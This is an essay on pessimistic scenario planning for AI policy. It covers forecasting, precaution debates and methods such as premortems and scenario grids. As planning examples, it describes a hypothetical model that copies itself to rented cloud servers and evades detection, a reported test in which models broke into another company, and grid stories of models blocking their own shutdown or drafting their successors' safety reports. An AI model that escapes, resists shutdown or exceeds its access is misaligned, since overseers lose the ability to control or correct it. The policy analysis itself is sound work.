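# Pessimistic scenarios in AI policy: preparing for bad outcomes without causing panic

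## What a pessimistic scenario is

A pessimistic scenario is a consistent account of how the future could go badly. Planners choose it for the harm it describes, and they need not believe it is the most likely future. Armies and oil companies used such scenarios for decades before anyone applied them to artificial intelligence.

Suppose an AI company has trained a model but not yet released it. During an internal test, the model copies its own files to cloud computers it has rented through an account in an employee's name, and keeps running there.

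The company might notice if it watches the traffic leaving its network. The cloud provider would have little reason to suspect a customer who pays on time. Outsiders are badly placed to notice, because they cannot look for a model they have never heard of. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers, of whom 17 expected companies to keep their advanced systems for internal use, out of public view. Even the company may not know what its models are doing. In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The OpenAI researchers running the test had been unaware of the break-in, according to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carries in Greek.

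It is harder to say which agency would be responsible. In the United States, the FBI investigates computer break-ins, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helps to defend networks, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates models. A model that rents a computer and pays for it has not clearly committed a break-in. A court can order a provider to switch off a machine once someone has identified it, but the provider could probably do so sooner under its contract with the customer. Copies running in three countries would involve three legal systems.

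An official who has read this far has a list of questions to start investigating, although nobody has yet said how likely the event is.

### Forecasts, worst cases and stress tests

A forecast is a statement of how likely an event is or when it will happen. A forecast about the same event might be "There is a 4 percent chance that an AI company will confirm, before 2028, that one of its models copied itself to outside computers" (the number is invented). It has a deadline and a test, so people can score it afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* contains real questions of this kind, such as when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The institute put them to its panel of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction.

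Many public statements look like forecasts but can't be graded. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". The statement gives no probability or date, so nobody will be able to say whether it was a good estimate. The last of the nine predictions in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is "AGI 2027", which gives a date but doesn't define AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people across most kinds of work). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone would grade it a year later. The question has some force because Benaich does grade these lists. Of the previous year's ten predictions, two came true, five came partly true and three failed.

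A scenario does not fail in that way. If no model ever copies itself anywhere, the story above was still not wrong, since it never claimed that one would. It can be incoherent, or it can be useless to the people who read it, and those are the grounds on which to criticise it. The two tools also combine. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the panel considered what rapid AI progress would do to deaths from disease, life expectancy and wealth. The scenario supplies the "if" and the forecast supplies the "how much". (That one was a fairly cheerful scenario. Pessimism is a choice of subject and no part of the method.)

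A worst case is the most severe outcome its author can think of. In the example, the copies multiply, nobody ever finds them all, and people permanently lose control of events. Someone can always make a worst case worse by adding another disaster. A seismologist's worst case is a terrible earthquake and a meteorologist's is a terrible hurricane, but neither is likely to plan for both on the same day. As the disasters add up, an agency soon can't use the scenario to decide how many people to hire.

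British risk planners therefore use a reasonable worst-case scenario, the most severe version of a risk that they judge plausible enough to prepare for. For the runaway model, this might mean copies at four cloud providers in three countries and a two-week delay before the company tells any government. These details are matters of judgment and people will argue about them, but the argument is useful because it is about how many investigators the response needs, which foreign counterparts it should involve, and how fast it must happen.

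A stress test quantifies one part of a scenario by calculating how an institution would fare under a specified severe shock. For example, a test might calculate which hospitals would lose access to their records, and how long each bank could keep making payments, if the authorities had to switch off a large cloud provider's machines in one region for 72 hours. Central banks run stress tests on commercial banks. The result is a figure, such as days of operation or money lost. Like the scenario, it does not show how likely the shock is.

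### Why nobody can simply look up the odds

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the model that would produce those probabilities. The arrival of human-level AI is a very clear example. By contrast, an insurer cannot predict which house will burn down next year, but it can estimate the risk from decades of claims, and a rival with the same records would set much the same price.

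In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the American policy research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) collected estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, as of the beginning of 2026. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed and checked it. The median estimate in the latest large survey of AI researchers available to them was 2047. Central estimates from prediction markets, and from models that extrapolate from computing power, were in the 2030s. Some leaders of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years.

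The gap remains in newer figures. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a later round of the same survey, from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives that round's dates in Hungarian. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* follows Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, and the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* includes the median from an open forecasting survey.

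| Whose estimate | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Some laboratory leaders, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI | 2027 to 2030 |
| Survey by the AI Futures Project | AI beats humans at every cognitive task | 2030 |
| Metaculus users, in 80,000 Hours | AGI, by a four-part test | 2033 |
| Researchers, in Portfolio | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 |
| Superforecasters, Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2047 |
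| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | The same | 2050 |
| Researchers, in Portfolio | Every occupation becomes automatable | 2098 |

The two institute dates depend on most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave that an 80 percent chance. If it happens, 2050 is the middle date, but the experts' range is wide, with a quarter of the probability falling before 2039 and another quarter after 2065.

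Some of the spread comes from people answering different questions. In RAND's 2024 exercises, for example, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had. But definitions do not explain everything in the table. The 2042 and 2098 dates come from one survey, and by the definitions that AI Impacts uses, they ought to be close together. The 2042 milestone is AI that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2098 milestone is the point at which machines "could be built" to do the same for any occupation, and an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that the later milestone also requires economic deployment, which would account for a delay, but "could be built" refers only to feasibility. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do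 not know why the difference is so large. A 56-year shift from a change of wording suggests that many respondents have no settled view.

The respondents may also be unrepresentative. About one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks staff at the leading companies are probably underrepresented. Those staff can see unreleased models, but they also have money and reputations that depend on fast progress, so it is not obvious which way to correct for their absence. Field and colleagues found that academic researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories.

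Some researchers disagree about whether AGI is possible or already exists, as well as about when it will arrive. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, in which 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists and 3.9 percent said that nobody can ever build it. The survey was small and online, so the percentages deserve little weight, but both groups had published or contributed to research in the field. In November, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that some experts say superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best humans, may arrive as soon as the following year.

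Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging these forecasts, and they are right, because the dates rest on different assumptions about how AI progresses. One camp expects that applying more computing power to current methods will produce AGI by the late 2020s or early 2030s. Another thinks that current methods lack something essential, which could take until the 2040s or beyond to find. A third doubts that even very capable AI would change the economy quickly. Averaging a forecast of 2030 with one of 2050 gives 2040, a date that neither forecaster's reasoning supports.

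More evidence will help, but it may not arrive in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes abilities that appeared suddenly while overall performance improved smoothly, and notes that such jumps make planning difficult. Surveys go out of date quickly even when progress is steady. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel to predict the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. The baseline was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

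The RAND review therefore recommends treating the forecasts as scenarios. Defence planners, for example, work out what they would do in a war over Taiwan even if they disagree about how likely one is.

### Where the method came from

The method also began at RAND, where the physicist Herman Kahn studied nuclear war in the 1950s by writing stories about it as if people in the future had written them. He called these stories scenarios. Kahn wanted officials to stop treating nuclear war as a single unthinkable event that left them nothing more to decide. He estimated that a network of shelters could cut American deaths from 30 million to 10 million. Both outcomes would be catastrophes, but Kahn's point was that 20 million lives depended on a choice somebody had to make years in advance. He thought leaders should make that choice coldly and saw emotion as a weakness in them.

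Pierre Wack, who began developing scenarios for strategy at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell in 1971, had nearly the opposite problem, because Shell's managers were comfortable rather than paralysed by dread. Like most large companies at the time, Shell had an "official future", usually a line on a graph extending present trends. Wack's planners wanted managers to see that this future depended on decisions by other people, above all the governments of the oil-exporting countries, who might have good reasons to decide differently. The planners worked on how managers saw the outside world before turning to strategy. In 1973 the exporting countries cut supply, the price of oil soared, and many large organisations took up scenarios in the confusion that followed.

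Shell's success with scenarios is the method's founding story, but the evidence for it is thin: mostly anecdotes, most of them from Shell. In the early 1980s, a team under the Shell planner Arie de Geus audited the company's use of scenarios and found that they had often not led to strategy. The team blamed the way the company made decisions afterwards more than the scenarios themselves.

### Who writes them about AI

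Governments want to learn from a pessimistic scenario whom to call and which powers they lack. Sarma and colleagues urge American agencies to add AI scenarios, including ones in which AGI comes soon, to the contingencies they prepare responses for. The story of the runaway model is useful to an interior ministry because it exposes a gap between three agencies, even if some technical details are unrealistic.

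AI laboratories need scenarios to set their own limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a framework that requires stricter safeguards once a model shows a particular dangerous capability. It is hard to decide where to set that threshold without imagining what somebody, or the model itself, would do once it was crossed. The laboratories also have a promotional interest in these scenarios, because a frightening account of what a product might do makes the product sound powerful. According to the RAND review, the companies that invest most in AI often make the boldest claims about its arrival. This is a reason to check a laboratory's scenario carefully, but it does not make the scenario false.

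Think tanks mostly want policymakers to give an issue higher priority before events force them to. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) is typical, including its title. An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI research and each generation speeds up the next. The paper describes how much research the leading companies already delegate to AI, concedes that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, and argues that policymakers should take seriously the possibility of full automation within a few years. Investors, such as those who read the research firm Citrini's scenario of an AI-driven economic crisis, want to know which of their assets would lose their value.

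All of these authors need busy people to act on something that has not happened, and a dry list of contingencies rarely persuades them. Kahn understood this and used jokes and body counts in his lectures. The lectures drew crowds, but they also persuaded some listeners that governments should ban nuclear weapons, which Kahn did not want. AI scenarios are misread in a different way, as predictions. *AI 2027*, the best-known of them, described a path by which AI might overtake human abilities in 2027, and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) later referred to "that prophesied AGI moment". The mistake is easy to make because the dates, names and details that make a scenario vivid enough to get people to prepare also make it look like a prediction.

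## When to plan for the worst

A ministry that spends three months planning for runaway AI models that copy themselves has three months less to spend on floods and bank fraud. Nobody knows how likely that scenario is, so the case for planning for it has to rest on something other than its probability.

People who favour pessimistic planning usually argue that it makes officials consider events they would otherwise leave out, lets them respond faster if one of those events happens, and produces plans that also help in milder cases. The evidence is better for some of these claims than for others.

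### What the planning could achieve

In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) used recent American history to argue that governments consider too narrow a range of events. The September 11 attacks ended George W. Bush's plan to reduce the country's commitments abroad. Revolutions across the Arab world drew Barack Obama back into the Middle East as he was trying to leave, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset the Biden administration's plans for a predictable relationship with Moscow. Chorev and Predd argued that policymakers could see the forces behind these events but mostly had not planned for the hardest form those forces might take. They expect AI to present the same problem this decade, and they want officials to prepare regardless of their own views on the technology's prospects.

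Three cases that went badly can't show how often planning helps. Measuring that would require counting the surprises that governments had planned for and the plans they wrote for events that never came. The examples do show that a government can know about a danger in general and have no plan for its severe form. Even critics of the method accept this. *The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a sceptical paper for the Brookings Institution, points out that American agencies had warnings before September 11 about aircraft as weapons. The agencies did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely and, in practice, treated a small probability as zero.

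The case for a faster response is simpler, because some preparations take years and a crisis does not shorten them. A common finding of RAND's research on advanced AI, according to its *Planning and Preparedness*, is that governments must develop the tools and plans for a crisis long before it starts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of job losses. A government can wait until it sees people losing work before it pays them more generous unemployment insurance, but by then it must already have found the money, set up the training places and passed the laws. The runaway model raises the same problem on a smaller scale. Lawyers at three agencies may need a week to agree on who can order a cloud provider to act, and they could work that out now.

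Sarma and colleagues concede that if the laboratory leaders who predict the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations in the RAND review would come too late. They conclude that governments should start immediately and favour measures they can carry out quickly. It also follows that a three-year timeline does not justify a ten-year programme unless the programme would be useful anyway.

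The claim that planning for hard cases also helps with easier ones has the least evidence behind it. Sarma and colleagues present it as a lesson from experience rather than a measured result. It is certainly true sometimes. For example, a plan for finding copies of a model at four cloud providers in three countries includes most of the steps for finding one copy at one provider.

But planning for the hard case has also gone wrong at RAND. Montgomery and Nelson cite work by Nancy Kanwisher, who found that 90 percent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Preparing for a surprise attack means keeping missiles ready to launch within minutes and building a chain of command for speed. Both make an accidental launch more likely. Planning for a hard case helps with an easier one when both need the same response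 in different amounts, but it can make the easier one worse when they need opposite responses.

### The asymmetry argument

The most common argument for preparing early is that preparing too little does more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues make this argument by comparing two mistakes. If AI transforms the economy in the early 2030s and the government is not ready, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators would be writing rules during an emergency. If the transformation instead comes in 2050 and the government prepared in the 2020s, it will have paid too early for technical staff, testing facilities and ways of tracking AI progress, but it would have wanted all of these eventually.

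The argument appeals to planners because it needs only a rough forecast. Suppose a preparation costs $10 million and would prevent a tenth of the damage from a disaster costing $100 billion (the numbers are invented). It would prevent $10 billion of damage if the disaster happened, so it pays for itself on average if the probability of the disaster is above one in a thousand. In general, the break-even probability is *C* / (*e* × *L*), where *C* is the cost of preparing, *L* is the loss and *e* is the share of the loss that the preparation prevents. Experts who disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive might still agree that the probability of a disaster is above one in a thousand.

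Sarma and colleagues then give several reasons not to take this approach too far. Money and staff devoted to speculative dangers are not available for present ones, or for speeding up useful applications of AI. Rules made early can be badly designed. Large companies can afford compliance costs more easily than start-ups, and barriers to open-source models would leave power with a few laboratories. Restrictions could also hinder people who use AI for defence. These drawbacks are easy to underestimate because they are spread out and appear late, and because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued.

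Their most serious objection is that the argument can justify almost any amount of spending. Under the formula, a disaster that is a thousand times worse has a break-even probability a thousand times lower, so nearly every safety programme passes once somebody enters human extinction as the loss.

The best reply is to look harder at *e*, which people who use the argument tend to leave out. A measure that would prevent none of the damage is worthless, however terrible the disaster. The second $10 million usually prevents less than the first, so each budget increase needs its own justification. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because estimates of *e* for a disaster that has never happened are partly guesswork, but it does make the person asking for money explain what the money would change.

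The other objections are weaker against planning than against regulating. Writing a scenario takes some staff time and imposes no compliance costs. The point about uncounted inventions also applies to the benefits of precaution, since nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

Much of the dispute arises because defenders of the argument have cheap preparations in mind, such as hiring people who can test a model, while its critics are thinking of licences and bans. Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with no-regret measures, which are worth taking in every future they consider. They name technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capabilities and forums for international coordination. That is sensible, but it doesn't settle what to do about measures that only make sense if AGI is near, such as strict safety requirements within a year or two. For these, Sarma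 and colleagues ask governments to state which timeline they assume and to reconsider as evidence comes in. They accept the asymmetry argument outright for security policy, which they say should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because a government loses much more by being unprepared for a dangerous capability than by building a testing facility too soon.

### Fear as a guide

Philosophers and lawyers had much the same argument about chemicals, nuclear power and climate change. It centred on the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before scientists have established that it will occur.

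The German philosopher Hans Jonas made an early and severe case for planning for the worst in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979). According to Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas thought that technology had made the effects of human action too large and too new to calculate from past experience. He concluded that nobody may gamble with "the existence or essence of man as a whole". He recommended a "heuristics of fear", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes as giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones.

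One objection to this approach is that researchers who count every alarming test result twice will end up with a false picture of the technology, and decisions based on it may do more harm than good. Jonas's defenders reply that a scientist wants to know the truth, while a regulator wants to avoid harm and can reasonably act on evidence that would not satisfy a scientist. So a forecaster who thinks a disaster has a 2 percent chance should report 2 percent, and a planner may still choose to prepare for it.

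That version of Jonas's argument is defensible, but it includes no rule for when to stop. Jonas even discussed tyranny and the "noble lie" as ways to halt an ecological crisis, and critics have called him authoritarian for it.

### Gardiner's conditions, applied to AI

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004), writing about climate change, narrowed the scope of precaution. He borrowed conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice for using maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The people deciding must lack reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face possible outcomes they cannot accept. In later work, Gardiner added that the bad outcomes must be realistic.

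Gardiner illustrated the idea with a choice between two options. One leads to either getting $100 or being shot, and the other to either getting $50 or a slap on the wrist. Somebody who doesn't know the odds should take the second, since an extra $50 is not worth the risk of being shot. Gardiner's everyday example was buying insurance.

Climate change fitted these conditions quite well. Estimates put the cost of stabilising emissions at about 2 percent of world production. Gardiner quoted the economist Thomas Schelling, who worked out that a permanent loss of 2 percent would mean American incomes doubled in 2062 instead of 2060.

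AI fits them less neatly. Its largest risks lack reliable probabilities. For example, there is no record of past losses of control over superintelligent machines from which to calculate a rate. But some other AI risks can be measured. Banks can count fraud cases, and using maximin where good figures exist would mean ignoring those figures.

Whether the outcomes are realistic depends on the scenario. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a useful standard from David Resnik. He considers a threat plausible if scientific arguments support it, such as a precedent, an analogy or a coherent mechanism, even if its probability is tiny. The runaway model scenario meets this standard because anyone with a payment card can rent a computer, and the Hugging Face break-in is a precedent.

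Human extinction and a permanent loss of control are clearly unacceptable outcomes. But maximin also requires an alternative whose worst outcome people could accept, and it isn't obvious that one exists. If one company stops developing AI, its competitors may carry on. To enforce a halt everywhere, a few governments would need a great deal of power, which they might misuse. The computer scientist Boaz Barak notes in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that tighter control of AI can reduce some risks while making concentration of power worse.

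The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Most people care about curing diseases, and a society that gave up AI to avoid its worst outcome might lose cures as well as profits. One reply is that some outcomes, such as extinction, are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. But *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* uses impossibility results to show that two plausible formulations of the principle are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Societies make such trade-offs whenever they let a laboratory study a dangerous virus.

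It makes more sense to apply Gardiner's conditions to one measure at a time. Giving up AI fails them because the gains it would sacrifice are enormous. A requirement that companies record where their models are running passes easily, since almost nobody would miss what it gives up. A two-year delay is harder to judge. It would barely show on Schelling's graph, but some people would die in those two years of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. Gardiner's conditions therefore support precautions that sacrifice little to guard against realistic catastrophes, but give much less support to stopping AI altogether.

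Other philosophers doubt that any one rule can capture precaution. *There is no core to precaution*, a direct reply to Gardiner, uses navigation as its example and finds a collection of different practices that nobody can rank from weak to strong. A captain who slows down in fog and a captain who posts a lookout are both being careful, and neither is following a weaker version of the other's rule. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak thinks these arguments should rest on risk-avoidance rather than on missing probabilities, since a person may reasonably give bad outcomes extra weight because they are bad. She also shows how to give worst cases more attention without giving them all of it. This suits planners better than strict maximin does, because they can use what they know about the odds.

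### Sunstein's reply

In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticized the strong version of the precautionary principle, which requires regulation wherever there is a possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. He argued that, taken literally, it forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. He thought no reasonable person could object to milder versions, such as the 1992 Rio Declaration's statement that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage.

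Precautions create risks of their own. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from bad drugs but also delays good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The cost of regulation can also shorten lives, since poorer people tend to die younger.

In Sunstein's example of arsenic in American drinking water, a regulator who must avoid every possible risk to life can't choose either the existing limit or a stricter one. In the worst case, arsenic might be killing more than 100 people a year under the existing limit. A stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six people. Regulatory spending can also cause deaths by making people poorer, and estimates ranged from one death per $7 million spent to one per $50 million. At those rates, the stricter limit could itself cause between four and about 30 deaths a year.

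If an AI company withholds a model that is good at finding security flaws, it keeps the model from attackers but also from the people who would have fixed the flaws.

Sunstein's argument defeats the strong principle, but risks on both sides need not be equal, and he has never claimed otherwise. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he supported special precautions against catastrophic worst cases. For irreversible harms of unknown size and likelihood, he suggested that regulators buy an "option" by paying now to keep the ability to prevent the harm later. A law that lets a court order every cloud provider to shut down a named model within the hour would be such an option. It would cost little and might never be used.

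In a later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems when it imposes high costs and risks, gives up large benefits or possible "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. The shutdown law mostly avoids the first two problems. The uncertain risk is that a government might use the law against a company it dislikes, so somebody should write that scenario too.

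### Imagined possibilities

Under uncertainty, planners often stop asking how likely an event is and ask only how bad it would be, even before they choose a precaution. The sociologist Lee Clarke calls this possibilistic thinking. Montgomery and Nelson object to it, though they see why planners do it, since the usual method fails when probabilities are unknown or when people round them down to zero. But planners who leave out probabilities still treat some scenarios as likelier than others, often the most frightening or the most detailed ones, and nobody checks these judgments because nobody has written a number down.

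Montgomery and Nelson's worst example is the "one percent doctrine" in the United States, under which officials were to treat a 1 percent chance of a threat as a certainty. They connect it with the country's fixation on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction. They also describe how Bill Clinton increased spending on biodefence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise, and how Ronald Reagan asked about the security of nuclear command after watching the film *WarGames*. The last example is weaker than they suggest, because Reagan's question was a good one regardless of what prompted it.

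For AI, they worry that the dark humour of the paperclip story distracts people from likelier dangers, such as an AI that somebody builds to seize power. In the story, a machine built to make paperclips exterminates humanity in a fight over resources, which they consider extraordinarily implausible.

Montgomery and Nelson want planners to keep using scenarios, but to use several at once, including dull ones, written by people who know the technology. They also want each scenario to be a "minimal rewrite of the future" that changes as little as possible about the present. Writers should not assume, for instance, that a rival army adopts AI quickly and without mistakes.

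This advice is good for institutions, which change slowly, but it has aged badly for the technology. A minimal rewrite of the future is only as good as the author's guess about how fast things are changing. In November 2020, Montgomery and Nelson said scenarios should not assume machine-learning approaches that did not yet exist. A planner who followed this would have had trouble imagining the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed less than six years later.

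Probabilities can mislead people as badly as scenarios can. Montgomery and Nelson's own example is the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once gave a 90 percent chance that human-level AI would arrive between 2005 and 2025, and later described that estimate as "complete gibberish". The best answer to their critique is to present a scenario with a forecast of its central event and the range of expert disagreement, so that readers can see when a frightening story has taken the place of an estimate.

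### Resilience without catastrophe

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose policies that presuppose a catastrophe. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organisations adopted them slowly. They consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy. They argue that governments should instead aim for resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it, which is valuable whichever forecast is right.

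They are particularly critical of drastic measures designed for superintelligence. If a government allowed only a few companies to hold powerful models, everyone would depend on those companies' security, and fewer people would be able to build defences. If AI then turned out to be a normal technology, the measure would have made society more fragile without any benefit. Sarma and colleagues adopt their argument that a new AI capability helps attackers only as far as practical obstacles allow. For example, a model that can explain how to damage a power station does not give an attacker physical access to one.

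Pessimistic planners and advocates of resilience disagree less than they seem to. Both would benefit from technical staff in government and better tracking of what AI can do, and a plan for running a hospital without its computers is a resilience measure by any definition. Resilience also needs scenarios, because a hospital that can survive a power cut may still be helpless if somebody quietly alters its patient records. Staff can't practise working without those records until a planner has thought of that possibility.

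The two sides disagree mainly about harms that leave no chance of recovery, or that arrive too fast for anyone to learn from the early cases. Resilience depends on absorbing harm and then adjusting. Sarma and colleagues warn that if AI replaced a large share of office work within a year, retraining and changing jobs might not be enough, because comparable new jobs might not appear in time. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that such speed is very unlikely because organisations change slowly. They may be right, but that is also a forecast, and a government that relies on it should at least know what it would do if the forecast proved wrong.

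### Which scenarios deserve the time

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, particularly ones for which preparation is inadequate. The problem with unlimited safety spending suggests that the planner should also be able to do something about the outcome. None of these criteria requires estimating a probability, and an official can check most of them in a few days.

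A scenario is plausible if every step has a mechanism or precedent that a specialist in that step would accept. It helps to ask a different specialist about each step, because an AI researcher may be wrong about steps outside AI. For example, a cloud engineer can say whether a model could rent computers in an employee's name, and a bank's fraud team can say how long the payments would go through.

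A scenario is consequential if the harm would overwhelm the services that normally deal with it, or if nobody could reverse it. A wave of AI-written scam emails would be unpleasant and expensive, but banks and police forces deal with scams every day.

To find out whether anyone has prepared for a scenario, an official should look for an existing plan and call the people named in it. Some AI scenarios need a response that already exists. If a cyberattack takes a payment system offline, the bank may respond the same way in the first hours whether a person or a model wrote the code, so the scenario needs a new paragraph in the old plan more than a separate plan. A runaway model is different, because three agencies could each assume that another was responsible for it.

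The last requirement rules out some of the most frightening scenarios. Sarma and colleagues observe that officials often ignore forecasts because they can't tell from a 20 percent chance of an event whether any action would change it. A story in which an undetectable superintelligence has already taken control has the same defect, because it gives a town's emergency planner nothing to do. If the story starts two years earlier, inside the laboratory, a national regulator may have a great deal to do. Whether a scenario is useful also depends on who is planning. A hospital can't hunt for copies of a model, but it can plan how to treat patients for three days without its cloud provider.

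## Choosing and writing the bad futures

A ministry preparing for runaway AI models rarely needs just one scenario, because a plan for a model that rents cloud computers may be useless against one that breaks into other people's computers. People who write AI scenarios mostly use one of three methods. Some assume that things have already gone badly and look for the causes. Others combine a few yes-or-no questions into a grid and write a story for every cell. A third group starts from the present and writes one detailed story forward in time.

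### Working backwards from a failure

In a July 2026 essay for Windows on Theory, Boaz Barak of Harvard and OpenAI imagines that within a decade or so the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks what could have led there. Planners call this a premortem when a team does it with its own plan.

The author first states the failure, including who suffered it and roughly when, then lists families of causes that could each have produced it. The author traces each cause back, asking at every step what made it possible, until reaching a decision that somebody could make today. It also helps to check whether the remedy for one family of causes makes another worse.

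Barak groups bad futures into five families, which can overlap. In the first, people use AI to carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or to build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In the second, people lose control of AI systems. In the third, a few people gain power over everyone else, either because they own almost everything or because they use AI to turn a democracy into a dictatorship. In the fourth, authoritarian countries become more powerful than democratic ones. The last family, which Barak calls "hot mess", covers disasters with no single cause. He guesses that if AGI goes badly, it will be a hot mess. He compares such a disaster to the First World War, which nobody intended to become a four-year global conflict.

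The check on remedies is the most useful part of the essay. Suppose a government restricts the best models to its own agencies and a few trusted companies. Terrorists lose access, but so do the journalists, legislators and courts that are supposed to watch the government. Barak worries that officials could have a staff of AI systems that would never leak, resign or refuse to pursue a political opponent.

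For cyberattacks, Barak leans towards wide access, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers, especially hospitals and city halls that can't afford security staff. He is less sure about biological weapons, where he sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to allow time for faster vaccines, early detection of outbreaks and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. OpenAI makes its money by selling access to models, so Barak has an interest in wide distribution, but wide access and restrictions conflict regardless of that interest.

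His example of a hot mess shows how the response to one problem can cause another. People lose jobs and blame AI, public opinion sours, and the construction of data centres slows. Computing power runs short, so AI companies reserve it for their most lucrative customers. Then terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The American government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so the best systems are used only inside the laboratories and for national security. China stops releasing its models and begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

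An official can work backwards from the war in that story. The war depends on two secret programmes, the secrecy results from the ban on release, and the ban results from an attack for which the government had prepared no response. Although the ban is a safety measure, it does more damage in this story than the attack. A ministry that took the story seriously might write down now what it would restrict after such an attack, for how long, and who outside the government would keep access.

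### Filling in a grid

Authors who work backwards find only the causes they can think of. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the United States, which used 15 National Planning Scenarios in the mid-2000s to work out what its emergency services should be able to do. Twelve concerned terrorism. The resulting list of capabilities also put terrorism ahead of other threats, and the scenarios were still shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

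Mengesha and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove such bias entirely, so they want authors to declare it. They picked four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks with AI and cyberattacks with AI. They also defined six dimensions with two possible values each:

- whether few or many actors have the capability
- whether the harm is tangible
- whether recursive self-improvement has taken place, meaning that AI systems have begun to improve themselves
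- whether a human approves the decisive action
- whether somebody intends the outcome
- whether the actor has authority to use the AI for that purpose

The team chose three of the six dimensions for each class in advance. Each dimension has two values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each one. If several fitted, it kept the most severe.

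For loss of control, the dimensions are concentration, type of harm and self-improvement. The stories in this table are invented to show how the grid works and do not come from the paper.

| Who has the AI | Harm | Self-improvement | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Tangible | No | An unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud computers and pays for them by draining customers' bank accounts. |
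| One company | Intangible | No | A ministry lets one company's model decide benefit claims. Two years later, nobody on the staff can check or change how it decides. |
| One company | Tangible | Yes | A laboratory's models build a successor that blocks its own shutdown. Engineers cut power to the whole site, and the sudden drop in demand trips the regional grid. |
| One company | Intangible | Yes | A laboratory's models write the safety reports on their own successors. Managers approve changes that they no longer understand. |
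| Many users | Tangible | No | Thousands of firms run purchasing agents built on the same free model. A shared flaw makes the agents cancel one another's orders, and pharmacies run out of insulin. |
| Many users | Intangible | No | Agents that nobody supervises any more write most of the public comments on draft laws. Officials can't find out what citizens think. |
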